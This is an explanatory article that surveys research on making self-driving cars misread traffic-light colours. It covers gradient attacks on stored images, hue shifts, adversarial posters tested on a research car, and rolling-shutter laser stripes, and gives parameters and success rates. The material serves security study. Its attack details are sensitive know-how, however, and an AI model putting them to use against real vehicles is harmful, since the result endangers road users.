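# Adversarial manipulation of colour perception in self-driving cars

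## How does a self-driving car read the colour of a signal?

Adversarial manipulation of colour perception means deliberately interfering with a self-driving car's cameras or recognition software so that the car misidentifies the colour of a traffic light or misreads a coloured road sign. The most dangerous error is reading a red light as green. In studies of this error, researchers have altered stored images, put printed patterns near traffic lights, aimed lasers and lamps at cameras and signals, and corrupted the data used to train recognition models.

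Most of these experiments use stored images. Others use real cameras and lamps, so optics, distance and daylight also affect the result. A few have used a moving vehicle, where maps, earlier camera frames and the brakes also have an effect. An attack that works on a stored image may fail on the road, so what each figure shows depends on the kind of test.

Colour matters this much because a car usually has no other way to learn what a traffic light is showing. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, observe that sonar, radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser) help a car perceive its surroundings, but only vision reveals the state of a standard light. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, still describe cameras as the dominant sensor for lights and signs, supported by lidar and radar.

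### From the lamp to the image

When a car approaches a red signal, light from the lamp passes through the lens of a forward-facing camera and falls on the image sensor, a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electrical charge. On their own, photodiodes register only shades of grey, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) explains.

To capture colour, manufacturers cover the sensor with a colour filter array, a grid of red, green and blue filters with one over each photodiode. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) traces the usual arrangement to Bryce Bayer, who proposed it at Kodak in 1975. The Bayer pattern repeats a four-pixel tile with one red filter, one blue filter and two green filters. Green has two because the human eye is most sensitive to it.

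Every pixel therefore lacks two of its three colour values. The camera's image processor fills them in from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The simplest method averages the nearest samples of the missing colour. On an example image in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this came within 3.4 pixel values of the true colours on average, so the reconstruction can be very good. A distant traffic light, however, covers few pixels. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average light in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, a standard collection of Californian street images, measures only 11 by 23 pixels. A lit lamp that fills a third of that height is seven or eight pixels across, and perhaps ten or twelve of its pixels sit behind red filters. Whether the lamp appears red in the image depends on those few measurements and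 the interpolation between them.

A camera sensor's colour filters do not separate colours cleanly. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of laser attacks, gives figures for one commercial sensor. Its green-filtered pixels register about 60% of green light at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, while its red- and blue-filtered pixels register less than 10%. This small leak is harmless in ordinary light, but strong enough green light drives all three channels to their maximum, and the result is white.

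Next the camera applies white balance, which removes colour casts so that a white object looks white under a yellowish street lamp as well as at noon. Human eyes do this easily, but digital cameras often struggle with it, according to *MSSIDD* (2024), a benchmark for image denoising. A strong colour in one part of the picture can lead the camera to adjust the rest wrongly. Yan and colleagues produced this effect with a laser, although they expected the resulting colour shift to be mild.

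Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. Yan and colleagues found this design in most of the vehicle cameras they looked at, including Tesla's. A light that shines for only part of the exposure colours only some of the rows, so a well-timed laser pulse can leave a coloured stripe across the image of a traffic light.

The sensor also responds to light that people cannot see. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, but typical camera sensors respond to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres, as Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. The red, green and blue filters in the colour filter array all let some of this light through. Consumer cameras have a separate filter to block it. Many cars lack this filter because it costs money, weakens the camera in low light and makes lane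 markings harder to detect, according to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. In these cars, near-infrared light appears in the image as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor, so a scene that looks normal to a person can appear redder in the car's images.

### From the image to a reported state

The software now has an image in which a few dozen pixels are red. Traffic light detection finds where the lights are in that image. Traffic light recognition then works out whether each light is red, yellow, green or off.

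*Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, shows that some systems find and classify traffic lights in one step, while others use a separate model for each job. (A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is the kind of learned model that long dominated image recognition.) In the one-step design, the network learns "red light" and "green light" as different kinds of object, much as it would learn "car" and "bicycle". In the two-step design, a detector draws a box around each light, and a second network classifies what is inside. The second network can be very small. One system built for the Bosch images used just six layers.

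An attack on colour in a two-step system must mislead the second network while leaving the detector's box in place, because without the box there is nothing to classify.

Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, uses two steps. Several research groups have attacked it because its code is public. *Traffic Light Perception*, Apollo's documentation for version 2.0, describes the process, though later versions may differ. The car first looks up its position in a high-definition map, a detailed three-dimensional record of the road and the objects beside it. If the map contains a traffic light ahead, the software calculates where the light's four corners should appear in the camera image. It uses a telephoto camera where it can, because the light appears larger there, and a wide-angle camera when the light is outside the telephoto view.

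The calculated position is not fully reliable, because the map, the car's estimate of its own position and the camera's calibration may each be slightly off. Apollo therefore marks out a larger rectangle around that position, called the region of interest, and searches for the light only there. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) object that this method works only on mapped streets, and that few maps record how high the lights hang. A faulty map entry can also cause a car to miss a light. In Autoware, another open-source driving system, the map-based detector skips any light whose entry lacks a proper subtype, according to Autoware's documentation page *category traffic light*. Because the region of interest depends on the map, it is also a target for attack.

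Within the region, Apollo's detector draws a box around each light. If it finds none, Apollo reports the state as unknown. Otherwise, the recogniser gives each box a probability for red, yellow, green and black, where black means the light is off. Apollo reports the most probable colour if its probability is above a set confidence threshold, and black if it is not. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, Apollo would report red for a red light that scores 0.90 for red and 0.05 for green. If the same light scored 0.40 for red and 0.35 for green, Apollo would report black, which here means only that the state is uncertain.

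The last component, the reviser, compares the result with earlier frames. When the new result is black or unknown, the reviser uses the last state that had been certain for some time. Because yellow comes after green and before red, it also changes a yellow that follows a red back to red. It leaves a definite red or green unchanged.

These checks deal with doubt, flicker and shade, but offer little protection against a confident mistake. A false green with a probability of 0.90 clears the threshold, and the rule about order allows it because lights do turn from red to green. If the false green lasts long enough to count as certain, the reviser will repeat it in later frames where the recogniser's output is uncertain.

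The car must know which light applies to it as well as what colour that light is. A junction may have one signal for the left turn and another for traffic going straight on. Apollo uses the map to identify the right light, while some systems without a map pick the largest and topmost one. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, trained models to report a colour and a permission to go for each of four manoeuvres from a single stored image. Their best model reported "go" for 13.7% of the manoeuvres for which the signals required a stop, and the weakest of the general-purpose models they compared did so for 32.2%. Many of these errors may come from choosing the wrong light rather than misreading a colour, but they show that a false green can occur without an attack.

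In the example, the light applies to the car's lane and the reported state is red. The planning software combines this with the route, the stop line and the surrounding traffic, and the car brakes.

### What a signal shows besides its colour

A driver who cannot tell red from green can still obey a traffic light because the lamps have fixed positions, with red at the top in a vertical housing. If something makes the red lamp look green to a camera, the lit lamp is still the top one, so its position contradicts its colour. For an ordinary light with three round lamps, position is the only cue in a single image, apart from colour, that shows which signal is lit.

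The position of the lit lamp in its housing is not always easy to read. Some housings are horizontal, some have more or fewer than three lamps, and at night the camera may record a glowing disc without the housing. Datasets have begun to label these details. According to Pavlitska and colleagues' 2023 survey, the German DriveU Traffic Light Dataset labels the housing's orientation, the number of lamps, the state and the pictogram, and its 2021 version contains 620 combinations of these labels. Many other datasets label only the state, so they don't directly train a model to locate the lit lamp within the housing.

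An arrow's shape shows which movement the signal controls, but it doesn't help the car detect a false colour. A red left arrow and a green left arrow can have exactly the same outline, so a car that reads the shape correctly but mistakes red for green will turn left against a red.

Road signs are better protected against colour manipulation because their outline, symbol and text survive a change of colour, and these usually settle the meaning. A stop sign painted blue would still be a stop sign, because it would still be an octagon with a word on it. The outline alone may not be enough, since many round signs differ only in what is printed inside them, and text becomes illegible at distances where the shape is still clear. Traffic sign recognition (finding a sign and deciding which one it is) has mostly meant assigning one label to the whole sign. Zhao and colleagues describe newer systems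 that read the components, symbols and words separately and connect them to traffic rules.

A model does not necessarily use a cue that is still available. In the laser experiments by Yan and colleagues, the lamps never moved, but Apollo still reported some red lights as green.

### Colour rules and learned models

Early systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The simplest rule is a colour threshold. *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots* (2024) describes one for pedestrian signals. Software first finds the signal and then sorts its pixels by hue, a number that represents the kind of colour regardless of brightness. Hues from 170 to 180 count as red and hues from 75 to 100 as green. The software classifies the signal as red if it has more red pixels than green ones.

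Rules of this kind remain in use because they work well on clean images. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, relies on one to label its red and green lights. When tested on 11,318 lights that people had labelled, the rule confused red and green in 0.40% to 1.34% of cases, depending on the batch of images. The test was favourable because the rule received the exact outline of each light. The rule performed much worse on yellow lights. With a generous threshold it caught 87% of them, but only 6% of the lights it labelled yellow were yellow, and many of the others were red. People therefore labelled the yellow lights by hand.

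Shape-matching was the other common approach. A program searched the image for round lit areas or rectangular housings, or compared parts of the image with stored templates. According to *Hardware Accelerators for Autonomous Cars* (2024), these methods generalise poorly, and even a small change in a light's appearance can make them miss it. Many systems combined the two, using shape to find the light and colour to read it.

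A learned model is trained on thousands of labelled images instead of being given a list of hues or templates. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The finished model may depend on hue, brightness, the lamp's position in its housing, the sky behind it, or some mixture that no engineer chose. This is why learned models cope better with dusk, dirt and unfamiliar designs.

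A learned model's mistakes are also harder to foresee than those of a colour threshold. A threshold is easy to fool because it ignores everything except colour, but anyone can calculate how far the hue must move before red counts as green. A learned model has a boundary between red and green too, but nobody can read it off from the weights, so an attacker has to search for it.

### How researchers describe an attack

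Such a search produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration may be a faint change to pixels all over an image. It may also be an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern computed to mislead the model. The attacker places the patch in the scene.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and can calculate which changes would make it more likely to output green. The patch attacks in *Fool the Stoplight* are white-box attacks, with full access to the network's design, its weights and the data. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Zimmer and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit images and observe the resulting probabilities, perhaps through a debug interface on a car. A black-box attacker may still need to know something about the vehicle. In Kühr and colleagues'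 near-infrared attack, for example, the attacker has to find out whether the camera lacks an infrared filter.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. It depends on what counts as an attempt. When Yan and colleagues simulated laser light on stored images, they counted each traffic light once and used only lights that Apollo had read correctly beforehand. Apollo reported 45 of 248 red lights (18.2%) as green when the researchers could pick the best setting for each light, and at most 14.5% when they used a single setting for all of them. These rates do not measure the chance that a car would run a red light, because a moving car records the same signal in many frames and the false colour has to last through enough of them to affect the driving.

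Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish attacks that hide an existing light, attacks that invent one, and attacks that relabel one. Relabelling follows a class mapping, a rule that assigns a label to each kind of object. The correct mapping labels red lights "red", while the attacker's target mapping labels them "green" without changing the position or size of the box.

A stored map makes the first two errors easy to detect. If the map shows a light at the junction and the camera finds none, the software can slow the car down. If the camera finds a light where the map has none, the software can discard it. The same researchers confirmed this with an automated research car on a closed test site. Its software filtered out invented lights and defaulted to "unknown" whenever an attack hid a real one.

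A self-driving car cannot use its map to catch an attack that changes only the colour it detects for a traffic light. The map records where the light hangs and which lanes it controls, and the false detection matches it on both points. The map cannot include the light's current colour, which changes every minute or so, so the car relies on the camera for it.

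## How can a change to the image make a model swap red and green?

To get past the stored map, a red-to-green attack has to leave the detected box in place and change only the label. The attack is easiest to carry out and explain on a stored image, where the attacker can set every pixel value directly. A printed poster beside a real light gives the attacker far less control.

### The attack as a mathematical problem

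A traffic light detector takes an image, x, and returns a list of findings. Each finding has a box b, which gives the light's position and size, a confidence c and a label y. For an image with one red light, the correct output is

(b, c, red).

The attacker's target mapping, m, sends red to green, so m(red) = green, and leaves the other labels alone. The attacker looks for an altered image, x′, for which the detector returns

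(b, c′, m(red)) = (b, c′, green).

The box is the same in both outputs. The new confidence, c′, can differ from the old one but must be high enough for the driving software to accept the detection. Pavlitska and colleagues state the problem this way in *Fool the Stoplight*. They allow only an adversarial patch, so their x′ is the original image with the patch added.

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could simply paste a picture of a green lamp over the red one. Studies of stored images therefore usually cap how much any value in the image may change at a small amount, ε (epsilon). *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the usual cap as 8 of the 255 steps between no light and full brightness, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers use the cap in place of human judgement, assuming that a person will still see a red light if every pixel barely changes.

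### A classifier simple enough to work by hand

Suppose a classifier scores the lamp by subtracting the mean green value of its pixels from their mean red value. A positive score is classified as red and a negative score as green. A lamp with a mean red of 0.70 and a mean green of 0.40 scores 0.30.

Now an attacker lowers every red value and raises every green value by the same amount, s. The score becomes

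(0.70 − s) − (0.40 + s) = 0.30 − 2s.

The difference between the lamp's mean red and mean green reaches zero when the shift s is 0.15, and any larger shift makes the classifier report green. With a shift of 0.16, for example, the mean red is 0.54 and the mean green is 0.56.

A shift of 0.15 is about 38 of the 255 steps, nearly five times the usual cap. The classifier is crude, but an attacker can fool it only by changing the lamp's colour so much that a person would notice the red was gone.

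A larger lamp doesn't make the attack any easier, because each pixel then counts for less in the average. With n pixels, each red value has a weight of 1/n and each green value a weight of −1/n, so the weights always add up to 2 if you ignore the minus signs. For any classifier that multiplies pixel values by weights and adds the results, the shift needed to flip the answer is the score divided by the sum of the weights, again ignoring minus signs. Here the shift is 0.30 ÷ 2, or 0.15.

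In a learned network the total can be much larger. For example, a network might read 1,000 pixels in and around the lamp, each with a red, a green and a blue value. If training has given each of these 3,000 values a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, the total, ignoring signs, is 30. On an ordinary image most of the contributions cancel, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and about half of the weights are negative. The red lamp can therefore still score 0.30.

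The attacker, however, can move each value in whichever direction lowers the score. The 3,000 small effects then add up, and a shift just above 0.30 ÷ 30, or 0.01, flips the answer. That shift is less than three of the 255 steps. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.005, because its effects would mostly cancel. A network can therefore classify a grainy image correctly and still fail on a computed change too faint to see.

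### Following the gradient

A real network has many layers, but when the image changes very slightly, the change in the network's output is approximately a weighted sum of the changes in the pixel values. The weights are the numbers in the gradient, one for each pixel value, and each shows how quickly the output changes as that value changes.

Training uses the same calculation. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer is from the desired one, and uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights until the loss is small. An attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights.

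The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, describe it as one of the first and simplest white-box attacks. In its basic form, the attacker computes the loss for the correct label and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases it. For a red-to-green attack, the attacker computes the loss for "green" and moves every value in the direction that reduces it:

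x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for "green").

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so even a pixel with little influence moves by the full ε. For the simple classifier above, the method gives the same shift as the hand calculation. Every red value falls, every green value rises, and the blue values stay the same because they have no effect on the score.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a value more than ε from the original, the method moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Repeated steps don't help with the simple classifier, because its gradient is the same everywhere. In a real network, the best direction changes as the image changes, so repeated steps can make the model swap red and green when a single step fails.

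An attack on a detector must also keep the bounding box on the traffic light. The attacker can do this by adding the error in the box's position to the loss, which penalises changes that move the box away from the light.

Both methods normally produce a separate pattern for each image, which is impractical on a road because the camera's view changes as the car moves. A universal attack uses one pattern for a whole set of images. This pattern is harder to find because it has to work on lights of different sizes against different backgrounds.

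### Early attacks on stored images of traffic lights

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still search for an effective change by trial and error. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes such a search against the winning network from the Nexar traffic light challenge, a contest based on more than 18,000 dashboard-camera images. The network labelled a whole image as green, red or containing no light, with an accuracy above 90%. The researchers' program picked out visually prominent points, pushed pixels near them to an extreme value, and checked the network's output.

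In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light as green with 90% confidence. The researchers then took 1,000 images, excluded those the network already labelled green, and made it label all of the remaining 500 as green. On average they changed 3.23 of the 37,632 values in an image, about one pixel's worth. The search took about a fifth of a second per image.

This 100% success rate is not purely a red-to-green rate, because the 500 images included some that the network had labelled as having no light. The attack also did not have to preserve a bounding box. The network's input was only 112 by 112 pixels, so a distant lamp may have covered just one or two of them. Changing one pixel could then have replaced much of the evidence. Wicker and colleagues called an example of this kind somewhat artificial, since a car would also use other sensors, but this is weak reassurance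 about colour because those sensors cannot measure it.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2020) tried four published attacks on networks that classify traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Pavlitska and colleagues, who summarise the work, point out that it used only 477 synthetic images from the driving simulator CARLA. The study did not test a detector, and each faint pattern worked on only one image.

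*SITAR* (Yang and Yang, 2024) went further by attacking the whole of Apollo's traffic light software, from the map-based region of interest to the detector and the colour recogniser. According to the same summary, it used projected gradient descent to alter pixels anywhere in the image and tested the attack on 400 images. An attempt counted as successful if the light disappeared, the box missed the light, or the colour was wrong, so a success rate defined this way cannot show how often red became green.

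*Adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle (part 2)*, a student project at Nanyang Technological University (Cheong, 2023), used the one-step gradient method against Apollo's recognition model. The attack caused misclassification at ε values from 0.15 to 0.25. Rain, fog and the time of day generally made little difference, and Apollo's existing safeguards were mostly ineffective. If ε is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, these values correspond to 38 to 64 of the 255 steps, a plainly visible change at least as large as the one that fools the simple classifier. But one-step attacks are weak, so a longer search might succeed with a smaller change.

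Results also vary greatly between networks. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, tested this with stop signs. They computed a separate inconspicuous pattern for each network, printed the altered signs and moved a camera towards them. Among networks trained on American signs, the small one that many earlier studies had used gave the attackers' chosen label every time. A larger network did so 52% of the time, and a third never did. Success against one traffic light classifier may therefore be weak evidence that the same method would work on another.

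### Changing the hue of the whole image

The patterns in these attacks look like faint speckle or stray dots, which don't correspond to anything in a real street. *VATLD* (2020), which presents a visual tool for examining traffic light detectors, criticises most attack methods for not producing meaningful changes. An overall shift in colour is more meaningful, because lighting and camera settings can cause one.

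Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, attacked networks in this way. They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on a colour wheel that runs from 0 to 1, with red at 0, yellow at one sixth and green at one third. Saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is its brightness. The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the brightness alone:

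new hue = (hue + δH) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δS, kept between 0 and 1

new value = value.

"Mod 1" means that a hue that passes 1 starts again from 0. The program tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts for each image. It starts with almost no change in saturation and gradually allows more, so that the picture looks natural for as long as possible. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue shift was enough to cause an error. When the researchers wanted one particular wrong label, they succeeded 35.4% of the time by adjusting only two numbers.

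Laidlaw and Feizi developed a more flexible attack called ReColorAdv. It uses a function that assigns a new colour to each old one, rather than turning the whole colour wheel by one amount. Pixels that match before the attack still match afterwards, so outlines and shading survive. They limited how far any colour could move and made the attack favour functions that move similar colours in similar ways. Because uniform changes are harder to notice, they allowed shifts of up to about 25 of the 255 steps in each of the red, green and blue channels, three times the usual cap.

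The simple lamp classifier would still classify the lamp as red after a shift of that size, because moving each channel by 0.10 leaves a mean red of 0.60 and a mean green of 0.50. The learned networks in the two studies did much worse. The figures below all come from stored images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
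|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Hue and saturation shift (Hosseini and Poovendran) | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained to resist small pixel changes | Hue and saturation shift (Hosseini and Poovendran) | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-32 | ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi) | 92.2% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-32, greyscale images only | ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi) | 88.3% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-32 trained to resist small pixel changes | ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi) | 84.8% | 50.6% |

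Training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection from the hue shift, which can change a pixel's colour much more than that training covers. The same training helped considerably against ReColorAdv, whose changes are smaller. Converting the images to greyscale did not help, because ReColorAdv also alters brightness. Greyscale would also remove the colour information that a car needs to read traffic lights.

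These results do not apply directly to traffic lights. Hosseini and Poovendran require that a person sees the same object before and after the change, and a blue frog is still recognisable as a frog. But a traffic light's colour defines its state. Suppose the lamp in the earlier example has a blue value of 0.40, the same as its green value. Shifting its hue by a third of the wheel exchanges red and green exactly, and the score falls from 0.30 to −0.30. A person would also call the altered lamp green, so the classifier has labelled the picture correctly.

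Halfway through that shift, the lamp is yellow and its score is zero, so the simple classifier outputs green only after the lamp has passed yellow. A hue shift is an adversarial example only if a network's output changes sooner, while the lamp still looks red to people. How soon the output changes depends on the network's training, including any colour augmentation.

People also notice these changes more easily than the early work implied. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of real and altered photographs from 346 people. It tested the hue and saturation shift, two other colour attacks and three attacks based on image generators. None of the six produced images that scored within 0.2 points of real photographs on a five-point scale, the study's threshold for imperceptibility. The study did not test ReColorAdv, whose creators had judged visibility with an automatic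 measure of similarity.

Whether a person could notice the change matters less in a car, because nobody inspects the images the camera sends to the recognition model. Passengers see the actual lamp, which is still red. An attacker who could alter the camera's images would not need a subtle method, because they could insert a picture of a green lamp. The recolouring studies are more useful as evidence that a smooth change of colour can mislead a network, since stray light entering a lens can cause such a change without any access to the car's software.

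Some attacks recolour only parts of an image. ColorFool, which *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) briefly describes, divides the image into regions and identifies those where colour matters most to people, so that it can make its large changes elsewhere, for example on a wall that would look natural in many colours. In a street scene, such an attack would leave the lamp alone and recolour its surroundings, so it could work only if the network's answer depended on them.

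### A poster under the light

*Fool the Stoplight* shows that a traffic light's surroundings can strongly affect how a model classifies it. Pavlitska and colleagues left the lamp untouched and put an adversarial patch directly below the housing, where posters often hang on traffic light poles. Attackers can put stickers on a road sign, but a traffic light is harder to reach and its appearance changes as it switches.

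The researchers attacked detectors from the YOLO family, which find and label lights in one step. Such a network uses both the light and the area around it, so a pattern outside the light's bounding box can affect its label. In a two-step system, a recogniser given only a tight crop of the light would not have the poster in its input.

To compute a patch, the researchers placed it under every labelled light in the training images, scaled to between two and three times the width of the light's box. They then adjusted the patch by projected gradient descent to reduce a loss with four terms:

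loss = α · label + β · box + γ · smoothness + δ · green area.

The Greek letters set the weight of each term. The label term is small when the detector classifies the red light as green, and the box term is small when the box stays in the right place. Together they express the goal of keeping b and changing y to m(y). The smoothness term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels of the patch. The last term penalises large green areas. Without it, the search may produce something like a green lamp on the poster, which the detector may report as an extra light.

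The first tests used stored images from four datasets. Bosch has 4 labels for traffic lights, LISA has 7, HDTLR has 16 and DriveU has 20. The label and smoothness terms alone were enough for the patches to flip labels in all four. The Bosch images were the easiest to attack, perhaps because they have the fewest labels. On LISA and HDTLR, the models also missed some lights and detected false ones on the patch. In images with several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones. It was slightly less effective against the newer YOLOv8 networks than against YOLOv7.

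A patch that the researchers designed to turn red arrows green also made the detector confuse different kinds of green arrow, because the symbols look similar. A car could then get the permitted direction wrong as well as the colour. The researchers call the attack strong on all four datasets, but they give examples rather than attack success rates.

Next they tested printed patches with a real camera and a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. Their detector, a YOLOv7 network trained on the Bosch images, recognised this light almost perfectly in ordinary test photographs. To prepare the patch for real conditions, they randomly rotated it, moved it and changed its brightness while computing it. They photographed the light from 2 to 10 metres away. Even without a patch, the detector was reliable only beyond 6 metres, because at closer range the light looked much larger than those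 in its training images.

A patch 45 centimetres wide failed to suppress the red detection as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres did about equally well. The researchers judged success by looking at the detector's output for each photograph, so this test has no success rate either.

On stored images, a patch computed with the box term turned the red light green as intended. Unexpectedly, the printed version only made the red detection disappear, without a green one replacing it. The researchers then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. It showed that a patch computed without the box term had an area near its top edge that contributed strongly to a green classification, while the patch with the box term had no such area.

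The printed attack may therefore have worked differently from the mathematical description. The poster may have hidden the red light and created a false green one just below it, rather than making the detector read the red lamp as green. The result is much the same for a car if the false light is close enough to the real one.

### The poster and a moving car

In the final tests, a research car based on an Audi Q5 drove itself on a closed site at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, using a traffic light recognition system called ATLAS. ATLAS processes two camera streams in parallel, each with its own YOLO network. It combines their detections with earlier frames and the stored map to determine the state of the light that applies to the car.

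This made the attack much harder, because the false colour had to persist from frame to frame, and an arrow light's direction had to stay consistent too. The researchers computed new patches from images of three traffic lights at the site. The largest patch they tried, 80 centimetres wide, worked best.

The evidence again suggests that the poster partly acted as a false light. Patches computed with the box term or the green-area term did not produce successful attacks, and the patches used on the car looked more like traffic lights than those made for the datasets. ATLAS also accepts a box within a set tolerance of the light's position on the map, so a false green light just below the real one could pass that check.

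The attack failed at junctions where several lights applied to the car. The researchers had put a patch under only one of them, and ATLAS gave priority to the correct reading from an unaffected light. This is a substantial limit because many junctions repeat the signal for the same lane, but the tests do not show what would happen if every light had a patch.

At junctions with a single light, the patch only slightly reduced the system's confidence under a bright, clear sky, and the reported colour stayed red. Under cloud, the patch sometimes turned the reported colour green. The researchers do not explain the difference, but strong sunlight may change the printed colours in the camera image too much for the patch to work.

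The vehicle test shows that a poster can make a self-driving car treat a red light as green, but not how likely that is, because Pavlitska and colleagues do not state how many runs they made or how many succeeded. The distances are also approximate. They give a range of 1 to 7 metres when describing the set-up, but their results imply that the attack was most reliable from more than 7 metres away.

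At these medium distances, the car kept its speed instead of braking for the red light. Closer than 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes reported the true colour, but its output switched rapidly between red and green, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres, the system consistently reported red, but the car was too close to stop in time and halted past the stop line, inside the junction.

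## Can light aimed at the camera change the colour it records?

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan and colleagues shone lasers into camera lenses and made recognition software identify red traffic lights as green and green ones as red, without altering the signal or the car's software. A laser supplies its own light, whereas a poster under a traffic light relies on daylight to carry its colours to the camera. The poster that Pavlitska and colleagues tested with a car failed under a bright, clear sky.

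### What a beam does to the image

A beam strong enough to turn the image white causes overexposure, which blinds the camera without giving the attacker a false green.

A weaker beam shifts the colours in the image. A red laser raises the red values much more than the green and blue ones, so the whole picture looks reddish, including the road and other vehicles as well as the signal. When Yan and colleagues widened the band of coloured light, the detector's confidence that a traffic light was present also fell sharply.

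To colour only part of the image, the researchers pulsed the laser and relied on the camera's rolling shutter. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, give figures for a camera from Apollo's reference design. It has 1,088 rows, and each row starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the row above. With an exposure of one millisecond, about 33 rows are collecting light at any moment, so a very short flash colours only those rows, or 3% of the image's height. A longer flash colours more rows, and the stripe fades at its edges because the rows there are exposed for only part of the flash. With an exposure of ten milliseconds, which a camera might need in dim light, even the shortest flash would colour nearly a third of the image.

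Engineers have used this effect to send data from lamps to cameras. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) describes how a blinking LED appears as bright and dark bands that narrow as it blinks faster. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) adapted the idea to make a model mislabel objects lit by a rapidly changing lamp.

The fourth effect, disturbed white balance, could in principle change the recorded colour of a traffic light that the beam doesn't cover. But the change is likely to be mild, and Yan and colleagues based their attack on the stripe.

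The detector still has to be able to find the traffic light with the stripe over it. In tests with YOLOv4, a stripe that covered the whole traffic light barely affected detection, but one that covered only part of it sharply lowered the detector's confidence. This may be because the partial stripe broke up the outline of the housing.

### Why a green beam does not turn a red lamp green

Yan and colleagues model the stripe as light that adds to each colour channel separately:

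X′ = min(X + I · f(λ), 255).

X is the channel's original value and X′ is its value under attack. I is the strength of the laser light, λ (lambda) is its wavelength, and f(λ) is the share of that light the channel's pixels register. No value can exceed 255, the brightest level.

Suppose a green beam has a strength of 300, and the red, green and blue pixels register 8%, 60% and 10% of it. The beam then adds (24, 180, 30) to every pixel in the stripe. These are assumed values, but they show what happens to the lamps:

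| Part of the signal | Before (red, green, blue) | Under the green beam | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit red lamp | (230, 60, 40) | (254, 240, 70) | Yellowish |
| Dark lamp | (20, 20, 20) | (44, 200, 50) | Green |

The added light helps the attacker by making the two dark lamps look green. The lit red lamp doesn't turn green, because adding light cannot remove red.

A recogniser that averages the colour of the whole signal would misclassify the red light, because the beam raises the mean red value across three lamps of equal size from 90 to 114 and the mean green value from 33 to 213. But the top lamp remains the brightest, so a recogniser that relied on position could still identify the light as red.

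The same formula explains overexposure. With a beam ten times as strong, even the dark lamp is recorded as white (255, 255, 255). An attacker therefore needs a beam strong enough to colour the dark lamps but too weak to saturate all three channels. Added light cannot remove red, but white balance can, because it multiplies the channels and can use a smaller multiplier for red.

### Simulated stripes on stored images

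Yan and colleagues first drew simulated stripes over the traffic lights in 240 street images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving footage. In this test, Apollo reported about 18% of red lights as green. The stripes made green lights register as red in 86 of 250 cases (34.4%) with the best setting for each light, and in at most 26.8% with one setting for all lights.

The additive formula does not explain why green-to-red was easier, because it is the same for both directions. The cause may be what the recogniser learned. When the researchers varied the laser's strength in an early trial, a green light turned red over a continuous range of strengths, while a red light turned green only at scattered values. But in a separate search on sample images, about 23% of the settings they tried worked for red-to-green and only 10% for green-to-red.

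The size of the light in the image made no clear difference. The attack worked better on lights near the top and centre of the image, and the researchers suspect this is because the background there is usually plain sky.

All these rates depend on how closely a drawn stripe resembles a real one. Yan and colleagues made theirs brighter towards one side and added specks to imitate light scattered by a worn lens. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared that simulation with real laser stripes and found substantial differences, because real scatter changes with the angle of the beam and does not follow the assumed pattern. The paper also describes printed patches computed to mislead a model only when a laser stripe covers them. The patches' average success rate on stored images rose from 41.8% to 94.4% when Liu and colleagues modelled the stripe from recordings of real laser light.

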